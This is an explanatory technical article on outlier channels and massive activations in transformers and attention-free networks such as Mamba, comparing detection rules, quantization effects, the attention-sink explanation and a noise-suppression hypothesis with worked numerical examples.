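# Outlier activations in Mamba, recurrent and convolutional networks, and what they say about why transformers have them

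## What outlier activations are and how they are measured

Outlier activations are values inside a neural network that are far larger than the values around them. An activation is a number the network computes as it processes an input, unlike a weight, which is set during training. In transformers, the design behind most large language models, a few activations can be a thousand or more times larger than the typical one. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B at a point where the median magnitude was 0.2. Such values make it hard to run a model with low-precision numbers, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as the main obstacle to doing so.

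Researchers disagree about what causes outlier activations. Some attribute them to softmax attention, the operation that moves information between tokens in a transformer, and others to the crowding of many features into few channels. Researchers can test these explanations against each other by studying networks without softmax attention, such as Mamba.

### Tokens, channels and the residual stream

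A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Each position in that list is a channel. Papers also call it a "dimension", "feature dimension" or "neuron". BERT-base, a small transformer from 2018, has 768 channels.

The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, a large value stays in its channel until a later layer adds a value of the opposite sign. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few blocks near the end cancel them.

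A normalization layer usually sits between the residual stream and each layer and rescales the whole vector. The common version, RMSNorm, divides every channel by the vector's root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). LayerNorm, an older version, subtracts the vector's mean first. The divisor depends on all channels, so one very large entry makes every other entry of the same token smaller.

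Transformer layers alternate between a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, and softmax attention, which combines information across tokens. In attention, each token's vector yields a query, a key and a value. The layer scores a token's query against the key of each token up to that point. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted average of the values. Attention sinks are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a large share of the weight whatever their content.

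*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature (a property of the input, such as "this word is plural") as a direction in the space of activations. A vector with 768 channels has room for only 768 directions at right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using these overlapping directions to store more features than there are channels. Features stored this way interfere with each other. If two unit-length directions have a dot product of 0.1, a feature with strength 5 adds 0.5 to the reading of the other feature, even when that other feature is absent.

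### Outlier channels and massive activations

The term "outlier" covers two different things. An outlier channel has values far larger than those of other channels across most tokens. A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels at a few particular tokens, often the first token. The table below shows both, using invented numbers for a few of the channels and tokens in a layer with 100 channels and a text of 100 tokens. Channel C is 8 at every token, including those not shown. All other entries not shown are 0.3 or −0.3, in about equal numbers.

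| Token | Channel A | Channel B | Channel C | Channel D | Channel E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The (first token) | 0.3 | −0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | 400 |
| river | −0.3 | 0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| rose | 0.3 | 0.3 | 8 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| after | −0.3 | −0.3 | 8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| rain | 0.3 | −0.3 | 8 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Channel C is an outlier channel, while channel E is an ordinary channel that carries one massive activation. The massive activation has a much stronger effect on normalization. At "river", RMSNorm divides by 0.85, so an entry of 0.3 becomes 0.35. At the first token it divides by 40, so the same entry becomes 0.0075, and the massive value makes up almost all of that token's normalized vector.

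Outlier channels were discovered first. Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) found in *BERT Busters* that a few channels in BERT and related models have abnormally large LayerNorm weights, at the same position in layer after layer. BERT-base had two, and up to 95% of the tokens in a sample of Wikipedia text had abnormally large values in such channels. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, setting 48 weights to zero raised the prediction loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 weights at random positions raised it only to 2.00.

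In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied the effect in larger models. In a transformer with 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens, all in six channels. Removing these channels raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 600 to 1,000%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen channels raised it by about 0.1%.

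Sun and colleagues, who looked at single values, introduced the term "massive activations". In LLaMA2-7B they found at most four per text, in two fixed channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Setting those four values to zero raised the model's perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, but replacing them with their averages over many texts left it at 5.47. The model therefore cannot work without these values, even though their exact sizes carry next to no information about the text.

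The same paper tested whether massive activations occur in outlier channels. By the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier channels and LLaMA2-13B has 25, and none of them carried a massive activation. The distinction is less clear in BERT, where *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) found outliers with features of both kinds. They appeared in only a few channels, like outlier channels, but over 97% of them occurred at separators, full stops and commas, where massive activations are expected.

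### Detection rules

Papers use at least four rules, and each responds to something different.

The oldest criterion counts a value as an outlier if it lies more than six standard deviations from the mean of all values in the layer. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) used it for BERT in *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, and Pierro and Abreu (2024) later applied it to Mamba in *Mamba-PTQ*. Pierro and Abreu compare the largest absolute value in each channel with this threshold, so one extreme token is enough to make a channel an "outlier channel", whatever its values at the other tokens.

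Dettmers and colleagues count a channel as an outlier only if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. They chose 6 because keeping every channel with such values in 16-bit precision almost eliminated the damage from computing the rest in 8 bits. They chose the two percentages so that their smallest model, with 125 million parameters, would show exactly one outlier channel. These thresholds may not suit a network whose activations run on a different scale.

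Sun and colleagues define a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude of the hidden state (the residual stream after a given layer). They call the definition loose, and it fits small models badly. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) reports small transformers whose top values stay well below both thresholds but, like massive activations, persist across inputs in a few fixed channels. Many attention-free models available for study are also small, so finding no values above 100 is weak evidence that the phenomenon is absent.

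Kurtosis needs no threshold. It measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the values x of one token's vector, with mean μ, the formula in *From Attention to Activation* (2024) is

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (x − μ)²]²

Kurtosis is about 3 for normally distributed values. Because it uses fourth powers, a single large value can push it close to the number of channels. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) take 3 as the baseline because, if features point in random directions, each feature spreads over all channels and the entries of a vector should look like draws from a normal distribution. In a transformer with 200 million parameters, they found kurtosis far above 3. When they rotated the same vectors at random, it fell to almost exactly 3. The large values therefore line up with individual channels, which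 is odd because the layers connect to the residual stream through matrices that could use any other set of axes equally well.

*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci et al., 2024) uses a variant of kurtosis that does not subtract the mean. It first takes the root mean square of each channel over all tokens, then divides the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average square. The result ranges from 1, when all channels are equally large, to the number of channels, when only one channel is nonzero.

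Applied to the invented layer above, the rules give conflicting verdicts:

| Rule | Channel C: 8 at every token | Channel E: 400 at one token |
|---|---|---|
| Six standard deviations | No: the mark lies at about 25 | Yes |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Yes, if it recurs in a quarter of the layers | No: one token in 100 is below 6% |
| Sun and colleagues | No: 8 is below 100 | Yes: 400 is 1,333 times the median |
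| Kurtosis of one token's vector | About 75 at "river" | About 98 at the first token |

In the first row, channel C fails the six-standard-deviation test only because the neighboring 400 raises the standard deviation of the whole layer from 0.85 to about 4.1. If the 400 were 0.3, the threshold would drop to about 5, which channel C easily exceeds. A massive activation can thus hide an outlier channel from this rule. Kurtosis is high for both massive activations and outlier channels, so it does not distinguish between them. He and colleagues' variant of kurtosis is 92 for this layer and would still be 77 without the 400.

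Kurtosis figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Bondarenko and colleagues report an average kurtosis of 3,076 for an ordinary BERT with 768 channels. A vector of 768 numbers cannot have a kurtosis that high, so they must have pooled the values of many tokens.

The criteria can also give conflicting results on real models. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested 24 recent models against the thresholds for massive activations, taking the median within a single token's vector, and 20 passed. Qwen2.5-1.5B failed because its peak of 7,968 was only 574 times the median magnitude at that token, which was 13.9.

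### Why engineers found them first

Much of this evidence comes from work on quantization, which means storing numbers or computing with them using few bits. The usual symmetric 8-bit scheme represents each number as an integer from −127 to 127. The simplest method divides every entry of a tensor (an array of activations) by the same step size and rounds to the nearest integer. The step size is the largest magnitude in the tensor divided by 127.

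If the largest value is 3, the step is 3/127, or about 0.024. An activation of 0.2 becomes the integer 8, which represents about 0.19, so the error is small. If one activation in the tensor becomes 60 and the rest stay the same, the step grows to 60/127, or about 0.47. Every activation with a magnitude below half a step, about 0.236, then rounds to zero, including the 0.2. Only 13 of the 255 levels lie between −3 and 3, where all the other activations are.

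An engineer could clip the 60 instead, but the model may depend on it, as the experiments with zeroed outliers suggest. A separate step for each channel would solve the problem in principle, but it is awkward in hardware because matrix multiplication sums over channels. With one common step, as Bondarenko and colleagues explain, the processor can add up integers and rescale once at the end, whereas with separate steps it must rescale each channel's term before adding it.

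In the same paper, BERT's average score on a set of language tasks was 83.1 at full precision and 83.2 with 8-bit weights, but fell to 71.0 when the activations were 8-bit too. For a transformer with 13 billion parameters, Dettmers and colleagues measured a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision and 19.08 with 8-bit quantization that used one step size per tensor. Perplexity returned to 12.45 when they computed the outlier channels in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits.

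People who quantize models had a strong reason to look for outliers in every new architecture, and they measured what matters for rounding. In per-tensor quantization, the rounding step depends only on the largest value, whether that value recurs at every token or occurs once.

### The Mamba block

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) introduced the Mamba architecture as an alternative to the transformer. Mamba is a state-space model, which means it carries a fixed-size hidden state from token to token and changes it with learned linear updates. Earlier models of this type applied the same update at every token. Mamba computes the update from the input, so it can retain some tokens and ignore others. It has no attention or separate feed-forward blocks. The same type of block repeats throughout the network, with a normalization layer before each block and an addition to the residual stream after it.

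| Step | What happens | Where the result lies |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization | The layer rescales a copy of the token's residual vector | Inside the block |
| Input projection ("in") | A matrix maps the copy to two wider vectors, the main branch and the gate branch | Inside the block |
| Short convolution | Each channel of the main branch mixes with its own values at the few preceding tokens; a nonlinear function, SiLU, follows | Inside the block |
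| Step size, B and C ("x" and "dt" projections) | Two further matrices compute the settings of the state update from the main branch | Inside the block |
| State update | The hidden state takes in the current token and yields an output | Inside the block |
| Output gate | The gate branch, after its own SiLU, multiplies that output channel by channel | Inside the block |
| Output projection ("out") | A matrix maps the product back to the original width | Inside the block |
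| Addition | The block adds the result to the token's vector | Residual stream |

The state update is the part that replaces attention. In the form that Pierro and Abreu use, with the state h, the main-branch input x and the step size Δ at token t, it reads

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) · hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜ · xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ + D · xₜ

Here A contains negative numbers that are learned in training and then fixed, B controls how the input enters the state, C controls how the output is read from the state, and D is a learned weight on the input's direct path to the output. The step size Δ is always positive and acts as a gate, meaning a learned factor that depends on the input and multiplies another activation. With A = −1, a step size of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and gives the new token a weight of 0.1 (before B), while a step size of 3 keeps 5% and gives the new token a weight of 3. The tokens' weights need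 not sum to one.

The right-hand column of the table matters because studies measure activations in different places. Sun and colleagues measured massive activations in the residual stream of transformers. Quantization papers on Mamba tend to report values at the four projections, since those are the matrix multiplications that quantization is meant to speed up. Only the "in" projection works directly on a copy of the residual stream, and that copy is normalized. A huge value just before the "out" projection need not correspond to any outlier in the stream, because it may come from the output gate multiplying two moderately large numbers.

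Linear attention, a relative of this design, keeps queries, keys and values but drops the softmax. It stores the past in a fixed-size state, to which each token adds the product of its key and value. Hybrid models combine linear-attention or state-space layers with some layers of softmax attention, also known as full attention. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-H among the current hybrids. The latest version of Mamba, presented in *Mamba-3* (2026), works both alone and in hybrids.

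Like a transformer, a pure Mamba model has a residual stream, normalization layers and large matrices, and it predicts the next token. It doesn't have softmax attention, whose weights must sum to one, so it can help test whether outlier activations occur without it.

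## Explanations that blame softmax attention, and why they predict absence elsewhere

Softmax weights sum to one, so an attention layer always mixes something into each token, even when the text holds nothing relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls this constraint a widely discussed explanation of attention sinks. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko and colleagues) had already extended the explanation to outlier activations. If this explanation is right, there is no reason to expect massive activations in a network without softmax attention.

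### The do-nothing head

Each attention layer contains several heads, which are parallel attention computations with their own queries, keys and values. Heads tend to specialize. A head that links pronouns to names, for example, has nothing to add at a comma. Its best output there is zero, which leaves the residual stream as it was. The argument leads from there to massive activations in four steps:

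1. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the head cannot set them all to zero.
2. The head can still output almost nothing if it places nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Tokens with little meaning, such as the first token or a comma, suit this purpose.
3. For that to work, the chosen token's key must score far above every other key, for many different queries.
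4. Keys come from normalized vectors, and normalization limits how far a token can stand out. An extreme value in the residual stream gets around the limit because it dominates the token's normalized vector. An earlier feed-forward block therefore learns to produce one.

Bondarenko and colleagues arrived at this argument by studying BERT. The attention head corresponding to the channel with the most outliers put almost all its weight on separators, full stops and commas, which had small value vectors. In some texts, the head moved part of that weight to other tokens and so made a partial update. In a vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens, uninformative background patches played the same role as punctuation. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in LLaMA2-7B. Tokens with extreme activations had small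 value vectors, and about 95% of them also received extreme attention.

The first token is a convenient place for an attention sink because it is the only one that all the others can see. *From Attention to Activation* reports that a model in which the first ten tokens could all see one another still had a sink, but at the fifth token.

A three-token text shows how large the difference in scores must be. Suppose the sink's value is 0 and the other two tokens have values of 2 and 1, with single numbers standing in for vectors. The other two tokens both score 0, and the sink scores M. Then

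weight on the sink = eᴹ ÷ (eᴹ + 2)

A weight of 99% requires eᴹ = 198, so M must be about 5.3.

| Score gap M | Weight on the sink | Weight on each other token | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 78.7% | 10.7% | 0.32 |
| 5.3 | 99.0% | 0.5% | 0.015 |
| 7.6 | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.0015 |

Each further tenfold cut in the output requires widening the score gap by about 2.3, and no finite gap brings the output to exactly zero. Longer texts need a wider gap, and with 2,048 tokens a weight of 99% requires a gap of 12.2. BERT-base computes these scores by dividing the products of queries and keys by 8, so a gap of 5.3 means that the products differ by about 42.

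The invented layer from the previous section illustrates the fourth step. After normalization, the 400 in channel E makes up almost all of the first token's vector. Any token with such a large value there gets nearly the same normalized vector, whatever the word, so its key hardly varies and queries can learn to match it.

However, a value of 85 would already account for 99% of the vector's squared length, so the argument explains why a sink token has a large activation better than it explains why the activation reaches 400. Bondarenko and colleagues attribute the excess to softmax weights never reaching zero, which always gives training some incentive to widen the gap. Outliers should therefore keep growing as training continues. A later experiment in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* does not fit this prediction. When Sun and colleagues doubled the training data of a 7-billion-parameter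 model, sinks became more common, but the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 1,848.

These explanations predict that a network whose token mixing can output zero directly doesn't need a sink, and so doesn't need an extreme activation to create one. In Mamba, the weights on past tokens need not sum to one, and the output gate can shrink any channel to almost zero. Bondarenko and colleagues suspect that convolutional networks also sometimes learn to do nothing. That is compatible with their argument, which attributes outliers to the indirect way softmax attention does nothing.

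### Changing the softmax inside transformers

Researchers have tested the argument by giving heads an easier way to output nothing, training the model from scratch, and checking whether outliers still form.

Bondarenko and colleagues tried two such changes. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the attention weights so that the smallest fall below zero, then sets those to zero. In a setting that worked well for BERT, each weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03 before clipping, so any weight below about 2.9% ends up as zero. In a text of 128 tokens, a head can then output zero by spreading its weight evenly, because each token would get only 0.8%. The second, gated attention, keeps the softmax but multiplies each head's output by a learned factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token.

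In BERT, clipping lowered the largest activation from 735 to about 21, and gating lowered it to 39. With 8-bit weights and activations, perplexity was 1,294 for the ordinary model and 4.52 for the clipped one, close to the clipped model's full-precision score of 4.39. In OPT, a family of left-to-right text generators, gating lowered the largest activation from 340 to 8.7 at 125 million parameters and from 428 to 67 at 1.3 billion.

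In OPT, clipping lowered the largest activation to 63, but kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728 and the quantized model got worse. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. The exception is awkward because OPT resembles today's language models more closely than BERT does.

An and colleagues tried to isolate what the heads need. They trained five versions of GPT-2, a small language model:

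| Version of attention | Extreme activations |
|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | Yes |
| Adds a fixed learned vector to the output | Yes |
| Adds a learned vector whose strength depends on the context | Yes |
| Adds a learned key and value that compete with the real tokens for weight | No |
| Multiplies the output by a factor that depends on the context | No |

The third and fourth versions are the most informative pair because both add a vector that depends on the context, but the extra key can draw weight away from the real tokens only in the fourth. The heads thus seem to need a way to scale their output down, and adding a vector to it is not enough. An and colleagues also found no extreme activations in a GPT-2 with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately, so the weights need not sum to one. They conclude that softmax attention is the root cause.

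*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of gating, using models with 15 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Without a gate, the first token received 46.7% of all attention, and the largest activation averaged 1,053 across layers. With a gate on the attention output, these figures fell to 4.8% and 94, and perplexity improved slightly. Restricting the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so that it could never close, brought both problems back almost in full, with 45.1% of attention on the first token and a largest activation of 892. The do-nothing argument predicts this result, because a gate that cannot close gives a head no new way to output nothing.

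Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, replaced the softmax itself. For a token with score xᵢ, their function gives the weight

max(e^xᵢ − 1, 0) ÷ sum over all tokens j of |e^xⱼ − 1|

Softpick gives a token with a negative score a weight of exactly zero. If all scores are negative, the head outputs nothing and needs no sink. In a model with 340 million parameters, the share of heads that on average gave the first token more than 30% of their attention fell from 63% with softmax to zero with softpick. Kurtosis fell from 33,510 to 340, and the largest positive activation from 240 to 36. Activations in the last layer, however, were as large as in the softmax model. Zuhri and colleagues think that this layer probably needs large values to convert its vectors into predictions over the vocabulary. If so, some large activations are unrelated to sinks. At 1.8 billion parameters, softpick still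 removed the sinks, but the model performed worse than its softmax counterpart.

Clipped softmax and Softpick both allow weights of exactly zero and a total below one. In a shorter experiment in the same paper, Zuhri and colleagues separated these two properties by training a model with a function that allows exact zeros but makes the remaining weights sum to one. About a third of its heads still had sinks, compared with 48% under softmax (at a threshold of 20% of attention), and its kurtosis was 11,055, higher than the softmax model's 6,453. Allowing exact zeros was therefore not enough to remove the sinks or lower the kurtosis, which supports the first step of the argument, that the fixed sum is to blame.

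### Whether sinks and massive activations are one phenomenon

The experiments so far mostly removed sinks and massive activations together, as expected if the activations exist to create the sinks. Other experiments changed one without the other. The table compares results from two papers that measure sinks differently. Qiu and colleagues report the share of attention on the first token, while Sun and colleagues report the share of heads with a sink.

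| Paper | Change to the model | Sink measure | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | None | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| | Gate on the attention output | 4.8% | 94 |
| | Gate on the value vectors | 29.7% | 125 |
| Sun and colleagues | None | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| | Gate on the attention output | 4.5% | 202 |
| | Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 |
| | A function that squashes each channel separately, in place of normalization | 61.0% | 153 |
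| | Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Gating the value vectors mostly eliminated the extreme activations, but the first token still received nearly 30% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a sink does not require a massive activation. This weakens the fourth step, since a model can evidently make a key stand out in some other way. It doesn't affect the first three steps, which explain the sink and not the activation.

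Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one setting at a time. They attribute the usual pairing of sinks and massive activations to the pre-norm design, in which each block normalizes its input but adds its output to the residual stream without normalizing it. Extreme values can then build up in the stream, and the next normalization turns them into a nearly constant vector that an attention head can use as a sink. Adding a normalization after each block cut the largest activation to about a seventh of its original size but left the sinks almost unchanged.

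The last row of the table is harder to reconcile with the do-nothing argument. In that run, the model learned only from predictions with at least about a thousand tokens of context. Sinks became much rarer, but the largest activation grew tenfold. If massive activations exist to create sinks, they should have shrunk. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens, and that massive activations act as built-in constants for the whole network. They still regard sinks as a makeshift gate, because adding a gate that responds to the current token removed both sinks and massive activations, while a gate with a fixed setting left 42% of heads with sinks and a largest activation of 1,922.

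In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for a closer link but reverse the explanation, treating attention sinks as a consequence of massive activations and not an artifact of softmax. In Qwen3-4B and other models, they trace massive activations to one early layer, where the normalization weights and the feed-forward block together amplify the first token. From then on, the token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. They think this uniformity produces the sinks. When they zeroed the channels of the first token's vector with the largest normalization weights before it entered attention, the sinks weakened, and average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to as much as 64.9%.

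This shows that the activation feeds the sink in a trained model, but not why training produced the activation. An and colleagues describe much the same sequence, from large weights to extreme activations to sinks, but name softmax as the root cause. In their account, the large weights develop because the heads need a sink. The order of events within a trained model fits both views. Retraining with a different attention function is more informative, and in most such experiments the massive activations largely disappeared.

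Shi and colleagues' explanation must also account for the results in the table, where sinks survived without massive activations. Even in their own model, a sink appears in the layer where the massive activation forms, although attention in that layer runs before the feed-forward block. They suggest that the first token's vector is already rigid by then. If so, the sink depends on the vector's direction and can form before any value becomes extreme.

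The evidence suggests that sinks and massive activations are two distinct phenomena that usually support each other in pre-norm transformers. Softmax attention contributes to both, but the claim that massive activations exist only to create sinks looks too strong.

### Which outliers the argument covers

The do-nothing argument can explain extreme values at a few tokens, such as the 400 in channel E of the invented layer. It cannot explain values that are large at every token, such as the 8s in channel C, because a channel like that cannot make one key stand out. At ordinary tokens, channel C contributes the same amount to every key and so adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the softmax weights unchanged.

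*From Attention to Activation* also accepts that sinks may explain the most extreme values at the first token, but not the large values in the same channels at all other positions. The paper tests this with a function called softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax. If three tokens all score −5, their weights then total only 2%, so a head can output almost nothing without attending to a sink. In a small GPT-2, softmax-1 cut the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4%, yet outlier activations persisted in the residual stream. The paper attributes them mainly to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights during training.

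An and colleagues' learned extra key works in a similar way and did remove the outliers from GPT-2, but they measure outliers differently. They look for values more than 1,000 times the average magnitude, so they would not count an outlier channel that is 30 times the average. *From Attention to Activation* uses kurtosis, which responds to both kinds of outlier.

For networks without softmax attention, then, the argument predicts only that massive activations will be absent from sink-like tokens, such as the first token and punctuation. Even that follows only if massive activations have no other cause or use, which experiments on transformers cannot establish. Mamba keeps the pre-norm design, so something other than softmax could still make extreme values build up in its residual stream. A massive activation at the first token of a pure Mamba model would count against the softmax explanation,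 but an outlier channel would not.

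## The noise-suppression explanation, and why it predicts presence elsewhere

Outlier channels need an explanation that does not depend on attention sinks. One candidate is that they dampen interference between features in superposition, because an outlier channel makes every other channel smaller when the next normalization layer rescales the vector. This mechanism does not involve softmax, so it could operate in Mamba as well as in a transformer.

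### Origin of the hypothesis

The idea appears in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the "Smearing" Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing* (2023), a report by Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues from a hackathon run by Apart Research, an AI safety organization. They ask whether transformers develop outlier channels "to suppress the clutter that emerges from superposition and interference". Such a channel could become active in contexts prone to interference, which might be easier than changing how the network encodes its features. They raise this only as a question and give no derivation.

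Its experiments tested a different idea in a one-layer model that uses SoLU, an activation function that enlarges strong values relative to weak ones. SoLU models perform worse than ordinary ones until an extra LayerNorm follows the function. One possible reason is that the model smears weak features across many neurons and LayerNorm amplifies them again. Bagiński and colleagues removed the weakest 10% of activations at each position and looked for neurons whose removal did surprising damage, but no group stood out, and they found no compelling evidence for smearing. This result does not count against noise suppression, which requires LayerNorm to shrink weak values, not amplify them. None of the experiments measured outlier channels.

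Dettmers made a related proposal a year earlier in *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features* (2022), a blog post that he calls speculative. He suggests that transformers use outlier channels to remove noisy or irrelevant features. Suppose a channel holds about −60 at every token. When a layer computes a feature, it can remove that feature by giving this channel a weight of +1. This adds about −60 to the result, and a later nonlinear function turns the result into zero. A weight of −1 adds about 60 instead and keeps the feature.

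Dettmers's mechanism can remove some features and keep others, and it does not need normalization. But if the channel always held −60, a fixed bias (a learned constant added to the result) would have the same effect. The channel is more useful than a bias only if its value changes with context. In Dettmers's illustration, the value ranges from −20 to −67 over six tokens, so it could depend on context.

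### How one large channel shrinks the others

The hackathon version works through the divisor in RMSNorm. Take a vector with d channels, where one channel has the value a and the others have a variance of 1. The mean square of the vector is (d − 1 + a²)/d, or about 1 + a²/d. RMSNorm divides by the square root of this, so it multiplies every ordinary channel by

scale = 1 ÷ √(1 + a²/d)

For a width of 4,096 channels, typical of a model with about 7 billion parameters, this gives:

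| Outlier a | Scale of the other channels | The outlier after normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 64 | 0.71 | 45 |
| 111 | 0.50 | 55 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 61 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 64 |

An outlier therefore has little effect until it approaches √d, which is 64 here. When there are several outliers, their squares add, so six channels at 26 have about the same effect as one at 64.

The last column shows a side effect of the outlier, which remains far larger than the other channels after normalization and would dominate the next layer's input. RMSNorm usually has a learned weight for each channel, applied after the division, which can prevent this. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that these weights are mostly close to 1 but fall as low as 0.004 in an outlier channel. With a weight of 0.004, a normalized value of 61 becomes 0.24.

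They also prove a bound on the size of the normalized vector. Let r be the outlier's magnitude divided by the length of the whole vector, and let its weight be at most ε times the largest weight. Then

root mean square of the output ≤ largest weight × √(1 − r² + ε²r²)

For a = 200, r² is about 0.91. With ε = 0.004 and a largest weight of 1, the bound is 0.30, which matches the table. With ε = 1, the bound is 1, so without the small weight the outlier does not reduce the overall size of the vector.

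The abnormally large LayerNorm weights that Kovaleva and colleagues found in BERT's outlier channels don't contradict the noise-suppression explanation. BERT normalizes the residual stream itself after each addition, so those weights help create the outliers.

The derivation explains why a vector might contain one large component, but not why that component should be in a single channel. RMSNorm's divisor depends only on the length of the vector. Adding 3.1 to each of 4,096 channels changes the divisor about as much as adding 200 to one of them, but no outlier rule would flag it. The concentration doesn't seem to depend on having a small per-channel weight to mute the large value. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues trained a transformer whose RMSNorm had one weight shared by all channels, and the heavy tails remained. Outliers also appeared in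 He and colleagues' models without trainable normalization weights. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the optimizer aligns large values with channels.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction changes little here. An outlier of size a among d channels raises the mean by a/d, so a value of 200 in one of 4,096 channels lowers every other channel by only 0.05, and subtracting the mean hardly changes the divisor. The shift matters more for massive activations in narrow networks. At the first token of the invented 100-channel layer, the mean is about 4.1, so entries of 0.3 and −0.3 become −3.8 and −4.4 before division. LayerNorm also removes anything that all channels share, so adding 3.1 to every channel would not change its output, but a large value in one channel still rescales the rest.

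### Whether shrinking removes noise

RMSNorm divides a feature's signal and the interference added to it by the same number. Their ratio stays the same, so rescaling alone does not suppress noise.

Something later in the network has to treat small values differently from large ones. The simplest example is ReLU, which turns negative values into zero and leaves positive values unchanged. With a negative bias, it acts as a threshold. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) shows that a purely linear model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions, but a model with a ReLU can, because the ReLU filters out small interference.

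Suppose a layer subtracts 0.5 from each reading and then applies ReLU. One reading is a real signal of 2.0, and another is interference of 0.8.

| Scale | Signal before threshold | Interference before threshold | Signal after | Interference after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Halving the inputs removes all of the interference but also two-thirds of the signal's output. Scaling them to a quarter removes the signal too. At a width of 4,096, an outlier would have to be between about 80 and 248 to remove the interference and keep some of the signal.

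So the mechanism can work, but a network could get the same result more simply. If the layer subtracted 1.0 instead of 0.5 and left the inputs alone, the outputs would be 1.0 and 0. That is the same separation with a larger signal. In general,

ReLU(x/2 − 0.5) = ½ × ReLU(x − 1)

An outlier that always has the same size relative to the other channels therefore does nothing a fixed bias couldn't do. To be useful, an outlier has to grow relative to the other channels at tokens with more interference. This fits the report's suggestion of a channel that responds to context.

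RMSNorm already makes part of this adjustment without an outlier. When many directions are well spread in a space with d dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 1/√d, or 1/64 for d = 4,096. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found roughly this dependence on width in the output matrices of four families of language models. The table uses these overlaps to compare a token with 16 active features to one with 64, where every active feature has strength 1.

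| | 16 active features | 64 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Typical interference before normalization | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Divisor in RMSNorm | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| Interference after normalization | 1 | 1 |
| Signal after normalization | 16 | 8 |
| Interference with a constant outlier of 8 added | 0.45 | 0.71 |

Without an outlier, the interference after normalization is the same at both tokens, because more active features also make the vector longer. A fixed threshold of 3 would remove nearly all of it at both. A constant outlier makes the divisor less sensitive to the number of active features, so more interference remains at the crowded token than at the sparse one. A channel like C in the invented layer, which is 8 at every token, would therefore suppress noise poorly.

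Massive activations fit the hypothesis no better. They often appear at the first token, which has no earlier text to draw features from, so it should have less interference than most tokens. Noise suppression is a more plausible explanation for outlier channels whose values vary considerably between ordinary tokens.

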